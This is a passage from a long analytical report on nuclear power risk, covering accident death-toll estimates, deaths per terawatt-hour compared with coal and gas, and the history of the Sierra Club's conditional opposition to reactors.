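The Atomic Energy Commission had also paid for a study of how likely a severe accident was. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his team listed the ways equipment could fail, estimated a probability for each, and combined them. They put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year) and concluded that nuclear power was far less risky than dam failures or plane crashes. The Union of Concerned Scientists and the Sierra Club said a draft of the study seriously underestimated the hazards (Gruss 1974, *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC Safety Report*). Other reviewers objected that the study had missed many routes to an accident and that its data did not support its summary. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary.

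Two months later, Three Mile Island had one of the kinds of accident that regulators had neglected. They had concentrated on the rupture of a large pipe, but a stuck valve and confused operators caused this accident. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators reduced it to a trickle. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had collected the reports and passed them on. The accident supported the critics' long-standing argument that no one could make such a complicated machine foolproof.

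The accident was also evidence against their view of what a meltdown would do. Of some 66 million curies of radioactive iodine in the reactor, only 14 or 15 curies escaped, less than one part in four million. Accounts in the 1970s commonly described a meltdown killing tens of thousands of people. This one killed nobody directly, and later studies found no clear link to illness nearby.

Chernobyl was the large release that opponents had feared, though from a type of reactor that Western utilities did not build. Two workers died in the explosion. Radiation sickness affected 134 plant staff and emergency workers and killed 28 of them within months, according to *Sources and Effects of Ionizing Radiation* (2011), a review by UNSCEAR, the United Nations committee on radiation. Soviet authorities were slow to stop children from drinking milk that contained radioactive iodine. By 2015, doctors had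 found 19,233 thyroid cancers among people who were under 18 at the time of the accident, and the committee later attributed about a quarter of these to radiation. Thyroid cancer is usually curable, and 15 patients had died by 2005. The committee found signs of more leukaemia and cataracts among the most exposed cleanup workers, but no persuasive evidence of other harm from radiation.

The Japanese government has attributed one death from the Fukushima accident to radiation, that of a worker with lung cancer. By September 2020, the official count of deaths from the stress and disruption of the evacuation had reached 2,313. In *Health effects on humans*, Little (2026) cites studies in which deaths among evacuated nursing-home residents rose by 50 to 200 percent, probably because the move disrupted their care.

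Deaths from evacuation are a foreseeable result of a reactor accident, because officials have to decide whether to evacuate before they know how much material will escape. Defenders of nuclear power sometimes leave these deaths out, on the ground that fear rather than radiation caused them. They have a stronger argument about how long people stayed away. After Chernobyl, the authorities eventually moved about 340,000 people. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said in the agency's *Chernobyl* (2008) that poor analysis of the risks had led to substantial unnecessary resettlement. Campaigners who exaggerated the danger of low doses may have contributed to that kind of mistake.

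### How one accident can have such different death tolls

Estimates of the eventual death toll from Chernobyl range from a few hundred to about a million. Most of the difference comes from how each estimate treats very small doses of radiation.

Radiation specialists measure dose in sieverts. A person receives about 0.0024 sieverts a year from natural sources on average, and several sieverts at once can be fatal. Studies of the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki show clearly that cancer becomes more common above about 0.1 sieverts. Below that, the increase is usually too small to detect. The linear no-threshold model fills the gap by assuming that risk stays proportional to dose all the way down to zero. The number of deaths is then:

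expected deaths = number of people × average dose × risk of fatal cancer per sievert

Multiplying the first two terms gives the collective dose, measured in person-sieverts. For Chernobyl this is about 400,000 person-sieverts, spread over some 600 million people in Europe and the former Soviet Union. The average dose is less than 0.001 sieverts per person, about what people receive from natural radiation in three months.

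The radiation consultant Ian Fairlie wrote the TORCH-2016 report for an Austrian environmental group, Global 2000/Friends of the Earth Austria, and a Vienna city office paid for it, as he discloses in *Independent Report on Health Effects 30 Years After Chernobyl*. The report estimates 40,000 deaths by multiplying 400,000 person-sieverts by a 10 percent risk per sievert. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose standards most regulators follow, uses about 5 percent because it assumes that a dose does half as much harm when it arrives slowly. Its figure would give 20,000 deaths. The newer evidence somewhat favours Fairlie, because Little finds few signs in the Chernobyl studies that slow exposure is less harmful.

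The best-known low estimate, about 4,000 eventual deaths, came from the Chernobyl Forum in 2005, a group of eight United Nations bodies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine. It also relies on statistical modelling, but it covers only the roughly 600,000 workers and residents with the highest doses. The forum added about 5,000 deaths for another 5 million people with lower doses, according to The Moscow Times' *Greenpeace Challenges UN on Chernobyl*. The main difference between the estimates of 4,000 and 40,000 is how many people each includes.

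Greenpeace (2006) instead used national cancer statistics from Belarus to project 93,000 fatal cancers from Chernobyl. It also used population data to attribute 60,000 deaths in Russia over 15 years to the accident, and up to 140,000 in Ukraine and Belarus. These figures are much weaker because death rates across the region rose sharply after the Soviet Union collapsed, for reasons that included alcohol and failing hospitals, and because doctors looked harder for cancer after the accident. Greenpeace's nuclear expert, Thomas Breuer, told DW that nobody could say for certain how many would die (*Greenpeace Questions Official Chernobyl Casualty Figures*, 2006).

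UNSCEAR declined to project a number of cancer deaths among people with low doses because it considered the uncertainty unacceptable, not because it found the number to be zero. Among 600 million people with no extra exposure, more than 100 million would die of cancer. Another 40,000 deaths would increase that total by less than 0.04 percent, which no cancer registry could detect. For the same reason, the finding that cancer rates in Ukraine are not higher near the plant is weak evidence that very low doses are harmless, though Our World in Data's *Nuclear Energy* (2020) takes it as a sign that they are.

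The model also explains an older dispute. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at a government laboratory, warned that radiation from nuclear plants could cause 17,000 extra cancers a year in the United States, a figure they later raised to 32,000. They assumed that everyone received the average dose the rules allowed, 0.0017 sieverts a year. For 200 million people, that is 340,000 person-sieverts. At a risk of 5 or 10 percent per sievert, it would cause 17,000 or 34,000 deaths. Their arithmetic holds up well, but their assumption about exposure was wrong, since most plants in 1968 released less than 3 percent of the permitted amount in water and less than 1 percent in air. In 1971 the government proposed to tighten the limits about a hundredfold.

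### Deaths per terawatt-hour

A country that closes its reactors usually needs to get electricity from another source, so deaths per unit of electricity produced matter more than total deaths. Deaths per terawatt-hour includes deaths from both accidents and pollution. A terawatt-hour is about as much electricity as 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year.

Our World in Data counts 96,876 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity from 1965 to 2021. Reactors have since added about 2,800 a year, bringing the total to roughly 108,000 by the end of 2025. For each estimate of Chernobyl's death toll, the table adds 2,314 deaths for Fukushima and divides the sum by this total. For comparison, coal causes 24.6 deaths per terawatt-hour and gas 2.8.

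| Chernobyl toll | Origin of the toll | Nuclear deaths per terawatt-hour | Coal is deadlier by | Gas is deadlier by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 433 | Our World in Data | 0.03 | 970 times | 110 times |
| 4,000 | Chernobyl Forum | 0.06 | 420 times | 48 times |
| 40,000 | TORCH-2016 | 0.39 | 63 times | 7 times |
| 93,000 | Greenpeace, cancers only | 0.88 | 28 times | 3 times |
| 200,000 | Greenpeace, all deaths | 1.9 | 13 times | 1.5 times |

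Nuclear power is safer than gas even by Greenpeace's figures. Chernobyl would need to have killed about 300,000 people for nuclear power to be as deadly as gas. A book by the Russian biologist Alexey Yablokov and colleagues claims 985,000 deaths, a number few radiation scientists accept. That many deaths would make nuclear power deadlier than gas but still much safer than coal.

The figure of 433 consists of 30 early deaths, 19 later deaths among survivors of radiation sickness (most of them probably not caused by radiation), and 384 deaths from thyroid cancer. The thyroid figure assumes that 8 percent of the cases caused by radiation are fatal. An earlier version of the comparison gave nuclear power 0.07 deaths per terawatt-hour, from a 2007 study that also counted deaths from routine pollution and accidents at work. The current figure of 0.03 counts only deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima,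 so it leaves out deaths among uranium miners, for example.

It also treats the two fuels unequally. Researchers estimate coal deaths by assuming that a little more soot raises everyone's risk a little, with no safe level. The same reasoning, applied to radiation, gives the estimate of 40,000 deaths from Chernobyl. A consistent comparison would use it for both fuels, so 0.39 is a fairer figure than 0.03. Applying it to Fukushima as well would add at most about 3,200 cancer deaths and raise the result to 0.42.

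The coal figure is uncertain too. It comes from European plants with good filters, and Our World in Data suggests the world average could be four to nine times higher. In the United States, the death rate from coal power has fallen steeply. *Mortality risk from United States coal electricity generation* (Henneman et al., 2023) attributed about 43,000 deaths a year to coal plants from 1999 to 2007 but only 1,600 in 2020, or about 2 per terawatt-hour. Replacing a reactor with coal power caused many more deaths in 1995 than it would in America today.

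### How often reactors melt

The world's reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. The three big accidents melted five reactors, three of them at Fukushima. That is one big accident per about 6,700 reactor-years, or one melted reactor per 4,000. At the first rate, the roughly 440 reactors now in operation would have a big accident about once every 15 years.

Rasmussen's estimate implied one expected accident in that time. If he was right, there was still about an 8 percent chance of three or more, so the record is evidence, but not proof, that he was too optimistic. His team had also studied two American designs, neither of which resembled the reactor at Chernobyl.

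Operating without a meltdown could show the industry only that the chance of one was below some limit. Suppose each reactor-year carries a chance *p* of a meltdown. The chance of getting through *n* reactor-years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small and falls to 5 percent when *np* is about 3. So after *n* reactor-years without a meltdown, one can say with 95 percent confidence only that the chance per reactor-year is below about 3/*n*. The same limit applies to tests of AI systems.

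In 1975 American commercial reactors had run for roughly 200 reactor-years without a meltdown. That record put the upper limit on the meltdown rate at 3/200 per reactor-year, or one every 67 reactor-years, a rate 300 times Rasmussen's estimate. It therefore did not rule out that the technology was very dangerous, and critics were right to say that the official assurances were based on models.

Since Fukushima, reactors have run for about 6,000 reactor-years without another meltdown. That record by itself shows only that the meltdown rate is below 1 in 2,000 per reactor-year. Regulators expect newer designs to do better than 1 in 100,000, but confirming this would take 300,000 reactor-years, or nearly seven centuries with today's number of reactors. The calculation also assumes that reactors fail independently, and at Fukushima one tsunami disabled three reactors. Confidence in estimates of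 rare accidents therefore has to come mainly from testing components, as was done in Idaho, and from studying small failures before they lead to serious accidents.

### What forgone nuclear power cost in lives

In *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, Kharecha and Hansen (2013) estimated that nuclear power prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009. They assumed that almost all the electricity would otherwise have come from coal. If it had come from gas instead, the estimate would be almost 90% lower.

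That estimate covers the reactors that utilities built, but the same method gives a rough idea of how many deaths the cancelled ones would have prevented. A one-gigawatt reactor that runs 90 percent of the time produces 7.9 terawatt-hours a year. Generating that much electricity from coal causes about 190 deaths, and from gas about 22. If all of the roughly 100 reactors that American utilities cancelled had displaced coal, they would have prevented about 19,000 deaths a year. If anti-nuclear groups caused 8 to 25 percent of the decline in construction, they would be responsible for 1,500 to 4,900 of those deaths a year.

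These are upper limits, because many of the cancelled plants had become surplus and would have displaced less coal. Even 19,000 deaths a year for 40 years would total fewer than 800,000, so Ng's claim that fear of nuclear energy caused millions of early deaths can be right only if it covers the whole world.

The German estimate is better because it concerns reactors that existed. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha used hourly data on power plants to model how they would have run if Germany had not closed about half its nuclear capacity after Fukushima. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. A 2019 version of the paper estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. At that rate, the closures would have killed as many people in a little over two years as the evacuation of Fukushima did.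 The version published in 2022 estimated the total cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths.

### Newer evidence against nuclear power

Some recent research supports the opponents. The INWORKS study followed about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States for decades. In 2023 it reported that the death rate from solid cancers rose by 52 percent per gray (equal to one sievert for this kind of radiation). The increase also appeared at low doses, and excluding lung cancer, for which smoking might have distorted the results, made little difference.

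The risk to any one worker is small. A career dose of 0.02 sieverts would raise a worker's risk of dying of cancer by about 1 percent, for example, from 25 percent to 25.3 percent. The study matters more for the argument about Chernobyl. If a fifth to a quarter of people die of solid cancers, a 52 percent increase per sievert means 10 to 13 extra deaths per 100 person-sieverts, close to the 10 percent risk per sievert that Fairlie used. This makes 40,000 deaths more believable than 433, though most Europeans received far smaller doses than the workers.

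A 2025 study from Harvard's school of public health linked about 20,600 cancer cases in Massachusetts between 2000 and 2018 to living near a nuclear plant. A second study from the school, published in 2026, compared counties across the United States and attributed about 115,000 cancer deaths over the same period, or some 6,400 a year, to living near a plant. American reactors produce about 800 terawatt-hours a year, so this would mean 8 deaths per terawatt-hour, which is nearly three times the figure for gas and would make most of the comparison above wrong.

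Critics object that the researchers measured distance and not radiation. Plants tend to stand near industry, ports and busy roads, and adjusting for income and smoking may not remove all the differences between places. The size of the effect is a bigger problem. People living near an American plant typically receive less than 0.00001 sieverts a year from it. Even if 100 million people received that much, the collective dose would be 1,000 person-sieverts a year, enough for about 100 deaths at the 10 percent risk per sievert. To explain 6,400, either the monitors would have to miss more than 98 percent of the radiation, or low doses would have to be over 60 times as dangerous as INWORKS found. Some other difference between counties seems a much more likely cause. A study that measured individual doses near the plants could show whether radiation is responsible.

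### Waste, weapons and rare disasters

Opponents also had a good case on waste. In 1970 the Atomic Energy Commission announced plans for a permanent store in an old salt mine at Lyons, Kansas, before it had studied the site properly. The state's geologist objected, and by 1972 the agency had to give up the plan. The United States still has no permanent store for spent fuel, though Finland has built one deep in bedrock. Stored spent fuel from power stations has caused very few known deaths. But it stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and a few decades of safe storage are little evidence that it will stay safely contained for that long.

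None of this evidence, including the statistics on past electricity production, accounts for the link to weapons. If a civilian programme helped a government build a bomb that destroyed a city, the deaths could exceed all those in the table.

Averages are also a poor guide to rare disasters. Another accident with 40,000 deaths would raise the nuclear figure from 0.39 to about 0.76, still well below gas. But deaths are only part of the damage. Chernobyl put nearly 800,000 hectares of farmland out of use. During the Fukushima crisis, the head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission prepared a worst-case scenario in which people as far away as Tokyo might have had to leave. That did not happen, so the death rate does not reflect how close it came.

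The war in Ukraine has made this concern more pressing. Russian forces seized the Zaporizhzhia plant, the largest in Europe, in March 2022. Fighting repeatedly cut the power lines that run its cooling pumps, and in February 2025 a drone damaged the shelter over the ruined reactor at Chernobyl. Neither site had a major release of radioactive material through 2025. Rasmussen's methods for estimating how often equipment breaks can't estimate how often an army will shell it.

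### Which claims the evidence overturned

The evidence about reactors became clear before the comparison with coal did. Opponents of nuclear power in 1975 knew that coal was dirty, but the strongest evidence that fine soot kills people at ordinary concentrations came in 1993. A study published that year, which had followed about 8,000 adults in six American cities, found death rates 26 percent higher in the dirtiest city than in the cleanest. The coal figure in this report comes from a 2007 study that built on such work.

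| Claim | What later evidence showed | When |
|---|---|---|
| Routine releases will cause tens of thousands of cancers a year | Plants released a small fraction of what the rules allowed | Around 1970 |
| Emergency cooling will probably fail after a large pipe break | It worked in reactor tests, even with parts disabled | 1978 to 1989 |
| Any meltdown will kill thousands through radiation | A good containment can hold in nearly everything | 1979 |
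| Nuclear power is deadlier than fossil fuels | Coal is far deadlier, and gas probably is too | 1993 to 2007 |

Officials had also been wrong, since they considered a severe accident almost unthinkable until 1979. Premise 2 is true of the claims in the table, most strongly from the mid-1990s. In 2006, Ivan Blokov of Greenpeace's Russian office told The Moscow Times that the nuclear industry was "the most dangerous in the world", a claim that no longer had any good evidence behind it. A group that opposed reactors that year because of waste, weapons or the chance of a rare disaster was not contradicting the evidence, but it still had to explain why those dangers outweighed the deaths from coal.

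## The Sierra Club's conditions for accepting nuclear power

Premise 3 is that anti-nuclear groups kept opposing reactors after the evidence had changed. The Sierra Club is a good test case because in 1974 it wrote down its conditions for ending its opposition, and in 2024 it readopted most of that text. It had also accepted a reactor in 1966, so its history gives some idea of what could change its position.

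### The bargain over Diablo Canyon

In 1963 the utility Pacific Gas and Electric announced plans to triple its generating capacity within ten years. About two-thirds of that capacity would be nuclear, and most of the reactors would need sea water for cooling. One of the first sites was Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco. The Sierra Club's board fought the plant there to protect the scenery and declined to argue that nuclear power was unsafe. Some members still thought reactors were a fairly harmless alternative to burning fossil fuels and damming wild rivers, according to FoundSF's *Battle for Bodega Bay*. Pacific Gas and Electric gave up the site in 1964, after learning that the reactors would sit over the San Andreas Fault.

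The company then bought land at Nipomo Dunes, farther south, which the club wanted the state to turn into a park. *Diablo Canyon and the Transformation of the Sierra Club, 1965-1985* (Schrepfer, 1992) describes the compromise negotiated by the club's president, William Siri, a biophysicist who studied radiation and considered nuclear power safe. The company would leave the dunes alone and build in Diablo Canyon, elsewhere in the same county, if the club accepted the new site. In May 1966 the board agreed by 9 votes to 1, with two abstentions.

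The Sierra Club's board set conditions for accepting the plant. The plant could not harm marine life, its power lines had to avoid Lopez Canyon, and its air pollution and radiation had to stay within licensed limits. An outsider could check the route of the power lines on a map, and the regulator measured radiation.

Frederick Eissler, a teacher from Santa Barbara, cast the dissenting vote. He said that recommending a site amounted to approving a dangerous technology. The club had no policy on nuclear power, and he wanted it to adopt one. Siri and a local club leader had told the board that the canyon was a "treeless slot", though neither had been inside it. Martin Litton, a director who had missed the meeting, had photographs of its large oaks and unspoiled shore. The photographs and Eissler's questions about evacuation plans persuaded David Brower, the club's executive director since 1952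 and its best-known campaigner, to oppose the deal.

The board refused to change its decision in September 1966. The opponents then petitioned it to reconsider or, failing that, to hold the first referendum in the club's history. They wanted to ask members whether Diablo Canyon should stay untouched until the state had a plan for its coast. In January 1967 the board again refused to reconsider. It agreed to a referendum but replaced the opponents' question with a yes-or-no question that began with saving Nipomo Dunes. That April the members backed the board by 11,341 votes to 5,225. Schrepfer thinks they voted more to protect the club's unity and reputation than because of their views on nuclear power or even the canyon. A council of chapter representatives had told members that the real issue was who controlled the club.

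Brower's allies won a majority on the board a year later. In December 1968 the board voted to oppose the plant and asked the members to confirm the change, but the members refused in April 1969. They also defeated Brower and his slate by about three to one, after a campaign in which his critics accused him of overspending and defying the board. He resigned in May and founded Friends of the Earth with some of his supporters.

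The new group opposed nuclear power from the start. In 1971 it sponsored a meeting in France that called for closing all reactors until someone could prove them safe and find a way to isolate the waste for up to about 1,000 years. The Sierra Club, which had just lost its most prominent opponents of nuclear power, still did not object to it in principle.

### How the club came to oppose new reactors

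The directors voted twice in 1972 not to oppose nuclear power. They also took no position on a California ballot measure that would have imposed a five-year moratorium on nuclear plants, although Brower came to a board meeting to argue for it. But they thought some reactors had too little margin for error. A resolution from that October, which the club still publishes in *Nuclear Power*, called for lower limits on power and fuel temperature "until adequate safety research has been completed", a condition that research could satisfy.

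Two developments in 1973 made the official assurances harder to trust. The core-cooling hearings, in which the club took part, showed that the safety case relied on computer models that nobody had tested in a working plant. In November, the Los Angeles Times reported that government geologists had found a fault in the seabed about two and a half miles from the Diablo Canyon reactors, one of which was three-quarters built. The designers had believed the nearest major fault was 20 miles away. Experts judged the newly found fault capable of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake, which would release about 13 times as much energy as the 6.75 earthquake the plant could withstand.

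The club's energy committee, which included Siri, still advised against supporting a moratorium, on the ground that every source of energy harms the environment. The board overruled it. On January 12 and 13, 1974, the directors resolved to oppose the licensing, construction and operation of new reactors "pending" three things:

1. National and global policies to curb "energy over-use" and unnecessary economic growth.
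2. A resolution of the "significant safety problems" in running reactors, disposing of spent fuel, and preventing the diversion of nuclear material to weapons.
3. Regulation strong enough to guarantee that the other conditions were met.

The club exempted research reactors from the policy and did not call for closing plants that were already running. Laurence Moss, the club's president and a nuclear engineer, abstained.

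The club's website dates this vote to December 12–13, 1974, but Schrepfer, who worked from the board's minutes, puts it in January. She must be right, because the club printed the resolution in its February 1974 bulletin (Sierra Club, 1974).

### Two readings of "pending"

On a charitable reading, the club had found some serious problems and was willing to accept new reactors once they were solved. At the same meeting, the directors asked Congress to spend at least $2 billion a year on energy research for five years, and their priorities included nuclear safety and waste management. They would have had little reason to ask for this research if they thought the problems couldn't be solved.

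Members seem to have understood the policy the same way. In a survey reported in the club's magazine in 1979, they agreed by 69 to 27 percent that existing plants should keep running but that utilities should build no more until the problems of waste storage, reactor safety and sabotage were solved. The magazine said that this was not "a radical opposition to nuclear power".

On a stricter reading, "pending" was a polite way to say never. The conditions were vague enough that the club could always find them unmet. This reading has since become more believable because the web page of the club's own nuclear campaigners, Sierra Club's *Policies*, quotes the resolution but ends the sentence at "fission process", just before "pending".

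Which of these readings is right depends largely on whether anyone could have told that the conditions had been met, which would have required a measure and someone to apply it.

The condition on growth had nothing to do with the safety of reactors. Even if a reactor could never melt down, the Sierra Club would not have accepted it until the world's governments adopted policies on economic growth. This had some logic, since Brower had argued in 1966 that more electricity would encourage more industry and a larger population, and on that view cheap, safe power was part of the problem. But the Club's policy did not specify how much growth was unnecessary. Growth in American electricity use fell by more than half after 1973, but this did not meet the condition, which required governments to adopt policies.

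In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a measurable goal for reactor safety. For people living near a plant, the risk of a quick death from a reactor accident should be at most a thousandth of the risk from all other accidents. The club could have adopted that figure or demanded a stricter one, but its policy instead referred to problems "inherent in reactor operation", which may be impossible for any engineer to remove. The doubt about emergency cooling that had helped bring about the vote had a fairly good answer by 1990, but the club did not revise its policy in response.

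The waste condition is the one most clearly unmet, because the United States still has no permanent store for spent fuel. The Department of Energy named three finalist sites in May 1986, and in Sierra Club's *High Level Radioactive Waste* the club rejected both the sites and the guidelines used to choose them. It also accused the department of a conflict of interest and objected to tying the search to a legal deadline of 1998. The club had reason to be suspicious, because one of the finalists, Hanford in Washington State, had come last of five in the department's own comparison. Still, a group that campaigns against proposed stores has some influence over whether its own condition is met.

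Some people in the club did not think any waste store could meet this condition. A contributor to a local Sierra Club newsletter, *SierraScape August* (2006), called the safe storage of nuclear waste "a fairy tale". In 2015 a lawyer for the club told a court that waste was a problem "for which there is no solution", according to the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear's *Sierra Club says stop making radioactive waste*. If the lawyer was right, a halt until someone finds a solution would be permanent.

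The club came closest to naming a usable measure when it wrote about weapons. In *Nuclear Exports and Plutonium Separation* (1984), it asked that nuclear fuel and equipment be exported only to countries that had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted international inspections. Anyone can look up whether a country has done this. But the 1974 policy was about "possible diversion", and inspections can make diversion difficult without making it impossible. The club did not say whether what it asked for in 1984 would meet the 1974 condition.

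Taken literally, the 1974 condition on regulation was one that no nuclear regulator could meet, because the regulator had to guarantee all the earlier conditions, including the one about global economic growth. Regulation improved greatly within a year, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission replaced an agency that had also promoted nuclear power, but the club did not say whether the new regulator was adequate. In 1980 the club asked for commissioners and staff who were "not committed by past experience to the nuclear industry". This requirement could be checked, though it might have excluded many of the people who knew most about reactors.

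At the same meeting in January 1974, the board set more precise conditions for offshore oil and oil shale than for nuclear power. It said that offshore oil exploration should wait for, among other things, full funding of a federal system for managing the coast, surveys of marine life in each area, and equipment able to contain and recover spilled oil. It opposed a general programme of leasing federal land for oil shale until research showed that the environmental problems could be solved or reduced to "a reasonably acceptable level", and it listed the questions that the research should answer. "Reasonably acceptable" is vague too, but it implies that the board would tolerate some damage, which nothing in the nuclear policy does.

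The directors disagreed about nuclear power, and vague wording may have allowed those who wanted better reactors to vote with those who wanted none, so the vagueness was not necessarily meant to deceive.

Two years later the club supported a proposal that specified who would decide whether nuclear power was safe enough. Proposition 15, on the California ballot in June 1976, would have required the state legislature to certify the safety of reactors and waste disposal by a two-thirds vote. Without that certification, the state would have stopped new construction and phased out existing plants. The procedure was clear, but a little over a third of the legislators could have blocked nuclear power whatever the evidence. Voters rejected the proposition. The legislature had meanwhile passed a milder law, which barred new reactors until the federal government approved a way to dispose of spent fuel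 permanently.

### After Three Mile Island

In May 1979, less than six weeks after the Three Mile Island accident, the board called for a phased closure of operating reactors. It also voted to oppose a licence for Diablo Canyon, a plant it had supported, at least officially, for 13 years. The plant still opened in 1985.

The 1979 resolution states no condition under which the Sierra Club would drop its opposition, and its reasoning leaves little room for one. It states that "the possibility of human failure dooms the nuclear fuel cycle to unacceptable risks". People will always make mistakes, so on this argument better equipment and training could never be enough. The Three Mile Island accident showed that operators could defeat a safety system, but the containment building worked, which the resolution does not mention.

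The board did not withdraw the 1974 policy when it adopted the new one, and both are still on the same web page. The club's official position is therefore inconsistent, because it is waiting for a solution to the safety problem but also holds that human nature makes a solution impossible.

The club's objections then spread to other kinds of reactor. In 1972 the board had agreed not to oppose research on breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they use, as long as the research took account of safety and the environment. In November 1986 it reaffirmed its opposition to funding that research. The board had also recommended fusion research to Congress in 1974, but at the November 1986 meeting it said that the development of fusion reactors for electricity "should not be pursued at this time". Fusion joins light atomic nuclei instead of splitting heavy ones. A fusion reactor cannot melt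 down the way a fission reactor can, and it leaves no spent uranium fuel.

A critic could say that the club was now opposing fusion even though it avoided most of the problems on the club's list. The club rejected fusion for different reasons, citing releases of tritium (a radioactive form of hydrogen), the difficulty of dismantling the plants, and high cost. It did not object to safe fusion research, as long as the research did not take money from renewable energy and efficiency. Forty years later no fusion plant sells electricity, so the club's doubts about spending money on fusion look reasonable.

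### The 2016 amendment and the 2017 memo

In June 2016 the Wall Street Journal reported that environmental groups were easing their opposition to nuclear power. The Sierra Club wrote to the newspaper that it "remains in firm opposition". A forum user reposted the letter under the title *In spite of Right Wing propaganda claims* (2016). On September 10 of that year, the club's board amended the 1974 policy.

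The published text records an amendment but doesn't explain it. The current version omits the 1974 bulletin's condition about energy over-use and economic growth, and keeps the other two almost word for word. The club had changed its mind about growth by then, or at least about how to talk about it. Sierra Club's *Energy Resources Policy* describes efficiency and renewable energy as "the engine of new economic growth".

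The amendment changed very little in practice, because the club still called for existing plants to close and did not try to define the remaining conditions. It did make the policy easier to satisfy in principle, since those conditions all concern nuclear power itself.

The next year the club had to decide what to do about unprofitable old reactors whose owners wanted subsidies to keep them open. Some states were willing to pay. In December 2016, for example, Illinois passed a law that supported two nuclear plants and also expanded renewable energy. Mann and Simons (2017) called nuclear energy "dirty energy" at the start of their memo, *Clarifying Sierra Club policy and protocols related to nuclear subsidies and bailouts*, and told the club's chapters that the default was to oppose both subsidies and extensions of a reactor's working life.

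The Sierra Club allows exceptions to its opposition to nuclear power, but only for a deal that "strongly favors efficiency, renewable energy and greenhouse gas reductions" and has only minor environmental effects. A chapter that wants an exception must send a written case covering everything from uranium mining to the risk of a catastrophe. Two internal groups, one from the campaign against coal and the other from the campaign against nuclear power, then give their views. The two heads of the energy programme decide, unless the board takes over the decision. If they agree to a deal, the club must still say "early and often" that it opposes nuclear power.

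This procedure specifies who decides and on what evidence, which the 1974 policy never did. Mann and Simons also acknowledge the main argument against closing reactors, that coal and gas plants may replace them and harm the people nearby. But the test is hard to pass, because an organization that considers nuclear energy dirty and dangerous is unlikely to judge the effects of running a reactor for another ten years insubstantial. The exceptions also only concern whether to tolerate a particular reactor as part of a larger bargain, so a chapter cannot use them to argue that reactors have become safe enough.

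### The readoption of 2024

By then, supporters of nuclear power had started asking the club directly to change its mind. ANS Nuclear Cafe's *Generation Atomic to Sierra Club* (2021), from the American Nuclear Society's news site, reports on an open letter whose signers included the climate scientists James Hansen and Ken Caldeira. The signers reminded the club that Siri and other leaders had once favoured nuclear power. The club described itself at the time as "unequivocally opposed to nuclear energy", which is hard to reconcile with a policy that begins by listing conditions.

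Pressure from inside the club was mostly against accepting nuclear power. Its Council of Club Leaders consists of delegates from 64 local chapters, who propose resolutions to the board, according to Bartholomew (2016), one of the delegates. In September 2023 the council asked the board to make opposition to nuclear power part of the club's work on climate change and to urgently replace existing reactors with renewable energy and efficiency. The vote was 30 to 8 with 6 abstentions, so nearly a third of the delegates who took part did not support the resolution. None of the club's published policies reflects any disagreement.

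On May 18, 2024, the board readopted the 1974 policy as amended, which was a natural moment to check the conditions. In the published resolution, the Sierra Club says that the problems of safety, waste and weapons "have not been addressed". That is a fair complaint about American nuclear waste, if "addressed" means "solved". But it is wrong about reactor safety, on which engineers and regulators had worked for fifty years, with tests of emergency cooling and new rules after each major accident. The board did not argue in the resolution that this work fell short, and it cited no evidence about accidents. The resolution also misdates the policy to 1970, so its drafters may not have looked at the original debate.

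The resolution adds some newer reasons, saying that nuclear power depends on heavy subsidies, takes money away from cheaper wind and solar energy, and has attracted "unfounded claims" about small reactors. The club had not changed the policy by the end of August 2026, and the 2024 resolution was still the latest board decision in *Club Documents*, the club's list of papers on nuclear power.

### Whether the opposition outlasted its reasons

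The club responded to bad news about reactors much faster than to good news. It came out against new reactors within two months of the report about the fault near Diablo Canyon, and against existing ones within six weeks of Three Mile Island. The successful cooling tests and the studies of deaths from coal smoke led to no comparable change. In fifty years the board relaxed its policy once, by dropping a condition that had little to do with reactors. The club's record on reactor safety therefore fits premise 3 well.

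Some of this has a fairly innocent explanation. A board has to respond when an accident happens, but nothing prompts it to discuss another year of safe operation. If the 1974 policy had required a review every ten years, with a report on each condition, the directors would at least have had to look at the favourable evidence, though they might still have kept the policy.

The case that the club's opposition has outlasted its reasons is much weaker on waste and weapons, because the original concerns still have some force. The newer argument about cost is also serious, given what recent reactors have cost to build. But if the club opposes nuclear power partly because it costs too much, solving every problem on the 1974 list would not end its opposition, and the club no longer states in its policy what would.

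None of this establishes premise 4, which is about motive, because people can vote the same way for very different reasons. The totals from the 1967 referendum suggest that two-thirds of the members wanted a reactor at Diablo Canyon, but many of them apparently wanted to end a quarrel. The directors who readopted the policy in 2024 may have honestly judged reactors too dangerous or too expensive, or they may have wanted to avoid a fight with the chapters. The gas industry's donations to the club may also have influenced the policy, but the policy texts contain nothing about them.

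The most informative test of the club's conditions has also never taken place, because the United States has not opened a permanent store for spent fuel. If it had, the club would have had to say whether one of its conditions was met. If the club had said no without a good objection to the store, that would have been strong evidence that its "pending" opposition was permanent.

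## Which organizations changed position, and the reasons they give

The Sierra Club's record on reactor safety fits premise 3, but the premise is about anti-nuclear groups in general, and they have not all behaved alike. Their positions today are of three kinds:

- **Unchanged opposition.** The group rejects new reactors and wants running ones to close.
- **Opposition with exceptions.** The group opposes new reactors, or accepts them only on strict terms, but would keep some existing ones open.
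- **Reversal.** The organization has dropped its opposition in principle, even if it goes on to reject most of the reactors that companies propose.

### Where the main groups stand

Greenpeace has not changed its position. Its American branch calls reactors "inherently unsafe", wants the United States to phase out its existing ones, and expects a major meltdown about once a decade. Historically, there has been about one major accident every 15 years, so the forecast is too high but not unreasonable.

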